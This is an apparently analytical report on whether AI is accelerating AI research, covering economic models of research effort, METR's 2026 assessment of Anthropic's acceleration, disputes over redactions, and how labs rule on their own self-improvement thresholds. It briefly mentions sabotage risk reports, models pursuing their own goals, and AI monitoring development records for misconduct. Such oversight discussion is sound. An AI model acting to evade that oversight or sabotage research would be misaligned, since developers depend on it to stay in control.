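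*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast. It argues that if much slower staff would badly hurt a normal company, much faster staff should help it a great deal. The post's best guess is that progress would be about 20 times as fast.

This argument assumes that speeding staff up and slowing them down have roughly symmetrical effects, which need not be true. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research effort to 18% of its old level, while increasing labour tenfold raises research effort only 1.8 times, close to the limit that compute sets. A better reply is that labour should still be scarce if companies have added compute much faster than staff. But in the estimates Cunningham's team collected, the world's stock of AI chips has grown about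 3.3× a year and the staff of leading companies 2× to 3×, so the gap is not large.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The response was strong and gave an estimate of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute.

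They then replaced compute in the formula with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. Each experiment became more expensive as models grew, even though computation became cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

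Neither estimate is reliable. The dataset has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham's team cites a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over time.

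Much of the dispute is about whether experiments must grow with frontier models. If small experiments can predict what works at large scale, better algorithms reduce the compute that research needs and ease the bottleneck. If experiments must stay close to the frontier, companies will use the same efficiency gains to train stronger models, and the experiments will need as much compute as before. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, but nobody knows how well this will work as frontier models grow.

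Evidence from 2026 suggests that both inputs matter, but it does not determine σ. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so agents must be valuable to the company, but they also use chips that could run experiments. The median answers to OpenAI's staff poll imply that losing 40% of a team's headcount is as bad as losing 30% of its compute. If σ is 1, this gives a rough estimate of about 0.59 for the weight of compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimate Kwa uses, puts it at about 0.45.

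Cunningham's team suggests asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be opinions, but asking about both would help show whether adding one input helps much without adding the other. Randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and compute would provide better evidence but be much more expensive.

### When acceleration lasts and when it fades

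Even if compute is plentiful, a doubling of research effort may speed up progress only for a while. Suppose λ is 1, φ is 0, and research effort and efficiency both grow 3× a year. A new AI tool then doubles research effort overnight, after which effort goes back to growing 3× a year. Efficiency improves twice as fast at first, but the company also reaches harder ideas sooner, so its rate of progress falls to 1.4 times the old rate after six months, 1.2 times after a year and 1.06 times after two. Eventually its methods are twice as efficient as they would have been without the tool, but improve no faster than before.

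For the acceleration to last, each improvement in AI has to add enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty. Chan and colleagues work out the condition for a company that has automated all its research and has no shortage of compute or data. If its algorithms become 1% more efficient, it can run 1% more AI researchers. These raise the rate of progress by λ%, while harder ideas lower it by β%, where β is 1 − φ. The result depends on the ratio r = λ/β:

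- If r is above 1, every improvement makes the next one come faster.
- If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate.
- If r is below 1, progress slows down, even though AI is doing all the research.

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this for three subfields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes values below 1, at which the effect would fade.

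Averaging the central estimates, Chan and colleagues get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means doubling the workforce more than doubles its output. The timing also depends on λ and β separately, not just on r. If both were half as large, r would be the same but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months.

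Like other estimates from historical data, estimates of r may be too high because they include some of the effect of growing compute, or too low because most leave out improvements made after pretraining. The number of researchers is also uncertain, since Ho and Whitfill counted people who had published papers. In addition, the estimates come from a much smaller workforce than AI might provide. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least two million researchers, but nobody knows whether so many could work usefully in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the same concern.

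A shortage of compute makes the condition harder to meet. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight for compute. This minimum is 1.8 with Greenblatt's weight and 2.4 with the weight implied by OpenAI's poll. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, the effect always fades unless φ is above 1. If φ were above 1, human researchers would cause accelerating progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

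Compute need not stay fixed, however. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that AI raises economic output, which then pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. This argument concerns the whole economy, so it does not refute the claim that a company with a fixed stock of chips would run into a limit.

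### How close current AI is to the condition

No company has automated all its research, so Cunningham's team looks for a condition that companies could check now. The condition depends on how much research effort increases when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their calibration, 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds about one point to a model's score. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if each point increases research effort by more than 15%.

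They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The fourfold figure is probably too high and covers only labour. With Greenblatt's weights, research effort would have risen by only about 5% per point.

The 15% requirement is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Cunningham's team assumed that efficiency and research effort both tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1. If efficiency instead grew 10× a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, r would be 2.1 and the requirement would fall to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. Across Epoch AI's 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year, the requirement ranges from 24% down to 4%.

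The gain from the newest models could also be larger than the average over 16 points. Reported productivity at Anthropic later rose from 4× to 12×. If research effort rose by the same factor, the increase would meet the 15% requirement only if the models gained fewer than about eight points in between. Both *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and Chan and colleagues conclude that AI does not yet meet the condition but is getting closer.

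Estimates of how far the acceleration would go are even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

### Attribution and further acceleration under Anthropic's policy

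The formulas can show how much a gain in productivity might speed up progress. If AI makes 90% of researchers' work 12 times faster, their output rises by a factor of 5.7. With Greenblatt's weights and no extra compute for experiments, research effort rises by a factor of 2.6. If λ is 1, efficiency initially improves 2.6 times as fast. If growth in training compute used to account for half of overall progress and continues as before, overall progress is 1.8 times as fast. With equal weights, it would be only 1.4 times as fast if σ is 0.5, and 1.9 times as fast if σ is 2. A twelvefold gain on most tasks could therefore produce either a modest acceleration or one just short of Anthropic's threshold.

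Dividing the credit between AI and compute is also difficult when each makes the other more useful. Suppose a company quadruples both its research labour, through AI, and its compute for experiments, so that research effort quadruples. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, either increase alone would have raised research effort only 1.6 times, so AI and compute each seem responsible for a factor of 2.5. Anthropic compares progress with what it would expect without AI's help, which credits AI with the whole 2.5. Revenue from AI products complicates attribution further, because it pays for compute, which the policy lists as an alternative explanation for faster progress.

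The policy requires that further acceleration seem likely, which rules out cases like the overnight doubling of research effort. This requirement is easier to meet than the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which assumes no growth in staff or compute. Kwa estimates that tripling compute every year increases research effort about 1.6× a year, so a company could reasonably expect AI and growing compute together to keep speeding up its progress even if AI alone could not.

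Rising productivity is not enough to meet this requirement. Suppose AI starts to double researchers' productivity every year at the company whose research effort and efficiency both grow 3× a year. If compute is not a limit, research effort then grows 6× a year, and the growth of efficiency rises towards 6× a year and levels off. The acceleration factor levels off at 1.6. For progress to keep speeding up in this model, productivity has to grow by a larger factor each year.

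Temporary spurts can look like the start of such a trend. Cunningham's team gives the example of software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity, which AI could improve at most twofold. If AI rapidly improves some parts of development, like this one, while others stay the same, progress will speed up and then stall. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures. Gains in architecture design would therefore be stronger evidence of further acceleration than another large gain in code speed.

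## METR's investigation inside Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal records from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. The report is the most direct outside evidence of acceleration at any AI company, but Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence before publication.

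### Access and independence

METR's investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and worked closely with the two Anthropic researchers it believed knew most about measuring acceleration. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, past measurements of algorithmic efficiency, and figures on training compute, headcount, code output and spending on agents. METR also saw staff surveys and forecasts for a future model.

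Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and excluded some topics from the interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on scores Anthropic had produced, though it did see sample tasks, graded answers and how much agents had spent on each task. The spending matters because a model can often score higher with a larger budget.

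Midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. The check had little bearing on the acceleration estimate, but it could have shown whether safety research was getting a fair share of the company's resources as progress sped up.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for the project, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

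METR depends more on access, since companies can refuse to cooperate next time. It acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticizing the redactions. It isn't obvious which way this dependence would bias the estimate. A high figure supports the case for the industry slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September, but it also brings the company closer to its own threshold.

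### The estimate from benchmark scores

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). According to the passage NDTV quotes, Anthropic appears to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

METR needed a date for each model, including those Anthropic never released. For these it used the day most employees could start using the model.

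In April, Anthropic estimated that its pace had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year since Claude Opus 4.5, a factor of 1.9. If the pace had then fallen back to 15.5, the average from November 2025 to October 2026 would have been about 21 points a year, a factor of about 1.4. The factor was still 1.9 in METR's analysis, which included the newest unreleased models. The two calculations may differ in their details, but this is fairly good evidence that the faster pace lasted beyond Claude Mythos Preview.

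The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. It allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the design of the index.

| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate in its Claude Haiku 5.5 safety document, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
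| METR's range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The widest range comes from assumptions about how difficulty varies among the tasks in a benchmark. Suppose a model's score rises from 90% to 95%. The model has improved a little if the newly solved tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, and a lot if they are far harder. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so this assumption matters most for the newest models, which determine the current rate. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone therefore cannot rule out a factor as low as 1.1.

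METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration was not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the other companies' models a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The 1.9 figure would still hold under the second explanation, but METR does not claim to know which is right.

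Two comparisons weaken METR's concern that the baseline was unusually slow. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score from any developer began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. METR's overall judgment uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, so almost all of the baseline falls after the industry sped up. Anthropic's earlier pace of 15.5 points a year was also close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the whole frontier. The two indexes are not identical, but Anthropic does not seem to have been unusually slow for the industry.

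### The overall judgment

METR's researchers did not expect this result. They reasoned that because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, a large acceleration would require a remarkable increase in the company's other inputs. After studying the internal evidence, most people on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, though some disagreed. The range of 1.3 to 3 covers the values that would not surprise METR and is not a statistical interval.

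The judgment draws on more than the AECI. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling, and it had measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning that it could not publish. This other evidence is presumably why METR's range goes no lower than 1.3, even though some versions of the benchmark analysis gave 1.1. People who had seen the same evidence still disagreed, so publishing all of it would probably not have settled the question.

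METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result. It is less sure about broader work, which matters because the threshold concerns aggregate capabilities. If well-specified tasks made up half of aggregate capability and improved at twice the old rate, while everything else improved at the old rate, the overall factor would be only 1.5. Acceleration could also be higher than measured, since METR has seen signs that the AECI sometimes understates how fast models' real-world effects are growing, and that some of Anthropic's growth rates have risen further in recent months.

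### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute could still have grown steadily, because the baseline already includes steady growth. The finding is evidence against unusually large training runs as the explanation for the past year's acceleration. Todd had considered such runs a plausible explanation for Mythos. The finding does not rule out an increase in compute for experiments or for running agents.

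The other causes are harder to separate. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed.

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, by October 2026. METR calls this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. It has not published a breakdown by stage of training.

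AI can account for 80% of the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress without having doubled that rate. Suppose the rate is twice the baseline and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2 times the baseline, so AI has raised it by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| Rate of progress relative to the baseline | AI's effect if it caused 50% of the increase | If it caused 80% | If it caused all of it |
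|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.7× | 2× |
| 3× | 1.5× | 2.1× | 3× |

These figures slightly understate AI's total effect, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI during the baseline period. The figures matter because Anthropic's policy compares progress with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. With AI responsible for 80% of the increase, the overall rate would have to be about 2.7 times the baseline to double that expected rate. That is within METR's range but well above its central estimate.

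Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and describes the investigators as colleagues, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, says only that it is plausible that the company's July models had crossed it.

### The Slack polls

In October, Anthropic staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, on average. This is the largest number in the investigation and the one METR trusts least. The Indian Express reports that it was double the gain staff had claimed a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

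Staff voted by adding an emoji to a Slack message. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount, as Infobae explains. Staff could also see earlier reactions, which could have influenced their votes.

Even accurate answers would reveal little about the rate of progress. Under the assumptions by which a twelvefold gain on 90% of researchers' work made overall progress 1.8 times as fast, a sixfold gain would make it about 1.6 times as fast. So the staff could have overstated their productivity by a factor of two without changing the result much. For the same reason, the apparent doubling of productivity since Mythos 5 may not have sped up progress very much.

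In its survey of technical workers, METR warned that measures of speed may not capture how AI makes more valuable tasks possible. A poll about speed can therefore miss the benefit of an experiment that nobody would previously have attempted, which could matter more than finishing ten routine ones early.

### Bottlenecks and autonomous research

Anthropic's researchers told METR in interviews that they mostly use AI as an assistant. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. But researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon. METR also had internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

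If AI can double the pace of research while people still direct the important work, the remaining human tasks have slowed progress less than the strictest bottleneck models would predict. But progress could still stall later if those tasks prove hard to automate.

METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments and data, and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information arrived and might have changed again with another few weeks of work. Since METR saw neither significant bottlenecks nor strong diminishing returns, it infers a significant risk that progress will accelerate further, but it published no forecast of how fast.

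Others have made bolder projections. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both projections extend short trends, and Anthropic's automation index can jump without a jump in ability, so they are better treated as possibilities to prepare for than as predictions.

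### Reactions to the result

METR's estimate was well above what some informed outsiders had expected. Earlier in 2026, the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI multiplied the speed of engineering work by 1.6 but the speed of overall AI progress by only about 1.15. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. thezvi was surprised only by how many people found the estimate surprising, since Anthropic had already reported a factor of at least 1.5 in September.

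Anthropic's staff had also warned for some time that progress was fast. Outsiders had some reason to discount these warnings, because AI companies benefit when people believe their products are improving quickly. METR, which has no product to sell, changed its mind after seeing the records.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford emphasized how much the result depends on unreleased models. Brinsa concludes from this that if a company's internal model helps build the next one, the months before the public hears about it are when oversight would be most useful. As the gap between generations shrinks, outsiders can learn less from launches.

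### The redactions and Anthropic's defence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. A table in the public version lists the kinds of evidence METR could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

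METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Redacting such evidence is a bigger problem than redacting a figure with one clear meaning, which a trusted reviewer can vouch for, because other readers might notice an explanation that the researchers missed.

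Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to know exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He called this a tradeoff and thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing it.

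McCandlish's argument is strong for technical details, because a competitor that learned which changes to training had worked best could copy them within months. The argument is weaker for summary figures, such as the total gain in algorithmic efficiency, which don't explain how to achieve the gain. But a competitor could still learn where to look from a summary showing that one part of training had improved much more than the others.

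Anthropic has both a commercial interest in secrecy and a safety argument for it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it removed a particular figure to slow down its competitors' research or to protect its own business.

thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as the price of the investigation, and supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Officials could then examine the evidence without publishing it. This would largely answer McCandlish's concern about competitors, as long as the officials kept the report secret and had experts who could interpret it.

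## How companies have judged whether they reached the threshold

METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but Anthropic itself decided whether it had met its own threshold. The company concluded that it had in an amended prospectus for its share offering on November 10, 2026. In February, it had reached the opposite conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, under an older version of its policy and based on quite different evidence.

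### Claude Opus 4.6 and the first Risk Report

In early February, Anthropic's policy still had its lower level, AI R&D-4, which applied to a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed that level, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate ways the model might pursue its own goals and explained how the company had reduced those risks. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the level, but conceded that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out.

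Anthropic had prepared for doubt about whether a model had crossed the threshold. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day it ruled that the model had not crossed the threshold. The ruling mattered less because Anthropic had already done much of what crossing the threshold would have required. This approach works well when the safeguard is a written analysis, but it would be harder to apply to an expensive safeguard, which a company has good reason to put off until it is sure the threshold has been crossed.

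Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version has no entry-level threshold, so the company never had to settle the question it had found difficult. It also began to publish Risk Reports covering all its deployed models. In the first, it argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

METR agreed with this conclusion but not with the case for it. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and Anthropic's framing of them could have affected the answers. If a company asked 16 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a researcher and all of them said no, as many as 17% of the whole staff could still believe that it could, at the usual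 95% level of confidence. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which would be 6% of the responses in a sample of 16.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic, in its reasoning, had considered whether a model could fully automate research but had overlooked how much research might speed up before that point. Nearly all the disputes since then have been about acceleration, which supports METR's objection.

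METR would probably have rejected the conclusion of Anthropic's risk report on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. A company can't wait for such evidence when it must judge a model that only its own staff have used. The second version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took into account corrections that Anthropic planned to make to the public report, but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

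### The August Risk Report

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, covers February to July. The company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before because its best tests of research tasks were saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Those tests could no longer rule out the threshold, so the company had to estimate the acceleration directly. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The company concluded that it had not reached the threshold but added that "we are less confident in this assessment", as SiliconANGLE quotes it.

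*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compares Anthropic's statements over several months, gives the most useful account of the figures. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". That could mean anything from a barely noticeable speedup to one just short of the threshold. METR had also read the private version and calculated that Anthropic's figures there implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, a company would make about 11 days less than two years of its earlier progress in one year.

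Nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Even METR's later estimate of 1.9, which used newer models, had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. In August, Anthropic ruled that the threshold was unmet because its best estimate was below 2. If it had required itself to rule out a doubling, the same figures would have led to the opposite ruling.

In its November review of the report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These judgments are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning that a company should reach before the danger becomes serious. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then. METR was firmer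 in its view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports.

It was also difficult to determine how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the speedup of 2025, but it believed that AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trends. Suppose a company's models gained 15 points a year on a capabilities index until new training methods raised the pace to 24. A year later, those methods yield little further improvement, and the pace would fall back to 15 without AI's help, but with it the pace rises to 30. AI has then doubled the pace the company would otherwise expect, even though progress is only 1.25 times as fast as the earlier pace of 24.

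Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a doubling on both comparisons. Whether the invented company had met the threshold would depend on whether its fast period lasted three model generations and whether AI was already contributing significantly during it, neither of which can be inferred from a factor of 1.97, or even 2.5.

Anthropic gave further estimates in the system cards for its autumn models, of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, in late September, and about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to thezvi. Both are lower than the figure METR derived from Anthropic's private data for July. The estimates may use different measures or include different models. Either way, someone reading the system cards in October would have thought Anthropic was still some distance from the threshold, although its private figures had almost reached it in the summer.

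### The share-offering filings

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus describing its business and risks. Anthropic filed one in October and amended it twice in the next fifteen days, while also publishing a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Zinner compared the three filings with the card. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* summarizes the first amendment, and ETV Bharat reproduces a statement that Sam McCandlish made between the two amendments.

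| Date in 2026 | Where Anthropic stated its position | Position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had failed to identify one in time in the past. It "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| November 5 | McCandlish's statement | It would report "in the coming weeks" on where it stood against its policy |
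| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | It did not consider that this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

The last two rows are compatible because Anthropic judged one model in the system card and its own rate of progress in the amendment. It based the judgment in the amendment on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Under its policy, either an observed or an expected doubling counts.

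A numerical example shows how Anthropic can find that no current model has shown a doubling and still expect one from its next models. Its models used to gain about 15.5 points a year on its index, so double that pace would be 31 points a year. Suppose they gained 29 points over the past year, which is 1.9 times the old pace. Suppose also that the company expects its next models to add 18 points in six months, which is 36 points a year, or 2.3 times the old pace.

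Anthropic also could not observe the effect of Mythos 5.2 on research when it wrote the card. It had only just released the model, and if the model speeds up research, the results will appear in later models built with its help. Judging whether a new model has doubled the pace of progress therefore always involves some forecasting. The other route to the threshold, in which a model replaces all of Anthropic's research staff, does not have this difficulty. Anthropic was more definite on that route, saying that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close.

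### Late evidence and rulings on forecasts

On November 2, Anthropic added an admission that it had already failed to notice one significant acceleration until it was over. It explained that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", since a benchmark score reflects research that people finished before the model existed. The case for using a forecast to decide whether the threshold has been reached starts with this admission.

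Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, each scores 4 points higher than the last, and any score could be wrong by up to 5 points. Then the pace doubles. The next model scores 4 points above the old trend, which could be an error. The one after it scores 8 points above the trend, which is more than error could explain. By then six months have passed, and the company has made as much progress as it would have made in a year at the old pace. Studying the evidence takes more time. METR's investigation lasted 11 weeks, long enough for about five months of progress at the old pace if the rate really had doubled.

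A company that acts on a forecast may strengthen its safeguards too early, which wastes money and some research time. A company that waits for proof will strengthen them late, which could leave models with inadequate protection during the period when they improve fastest. A threshold meant as a warning should therefore allow forecasts.

The drawback is that outsiders can check very little. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them. In the August dispute, by contrast, an outside evaluator could recalculate the figures. Anthropic could make its forecast partly checkable by publishing the index score it expects on a given date, which would tell competitors little about how to reach that score.

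It is also hard to tell which way a company's interests push such a forecast. If Anthropic declares the threshold met, it invites scrutiny and perhaps pressure to slow down, but investors may see faster research as good news. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the filing as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. One reason to take the determination seriously is that it appears in a prospectus, where companies are legally liable for misleading statements.

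### Where the determination appeared

In February, Anthropic said on its safety policy web page that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. In November, it disclosed in a paragraph of an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It also deleted the sentence saying it had not designated any current model, a change readers could notice only by comparing the two versions. Two days after the amendment, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on the policy page, whose latest dated entry was for the August Risk Report.

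Anthropic replied in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it planned "to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration", and wrote in the amendment that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. The report McCandlish promised is to include new safety and security steps and the company's own analysis of its speed. Disclosing a ruling before finishing the explanation is reasonable, and better than withholding it until a long report is ready. But that does not explain why Anthropic left the ruling off the page where it had posted the previous one.

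Anthropic's policy automatically triggers an outside review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that its expected rate of progress had crossed the threshold, but it did not name a model. Whether this conclusion triggers the review depends on how Anthropic interprets its own policy.

Other consequences come from Anthropic's own plans. For example, it intends to record all critical development work and have AI search the records for signs of misconduct by people or AI systems. The most demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in the November 2 filing that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models without meaningful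 human oversight, even if this becomes technically possible. Anthropic also said it is considering a policy change that would keep people in charge of development.

### Rulings at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's research thresholds, automation and acceleration, as "CCL not reached" (CCL stands for critical capability level). The acceleration threshold doesn't specify how many times faster research must become, so it is hard to tell from this result how close the company is. A published estimate of its speedup, like those in Anthropic's system cards, would be more informative.

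FutureSearch gives a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing its threshold by late 2027. This is a forecast of an announcement, so it depends partly on how the company interprets the threshold's wording.

OpenAI tests its models against its self-improvement levels before release. In a poll of its staff, nearly everyone preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. That result would be hard to reconcile with a ruling that the model was below High, though OpenAI could answer that staff might prefer the model even if it didn't have an equivalent impact.

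A judgment that OpenAI is below the Critical threshold would be easier to defend, because people still come up with nearly all the core ideas behind its newest models, and the company attributes the rapid fall in its pretraining loss mainly to causes other than automation.

METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Such an evaluation can show what a model can do. To check a decision on whether the model reached the High level, an evaluator would also have to know how much it helps OpenAI's researchers, which would require internal records like those METR saw at Anthropic.

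### Companies as judges of their own thresholds

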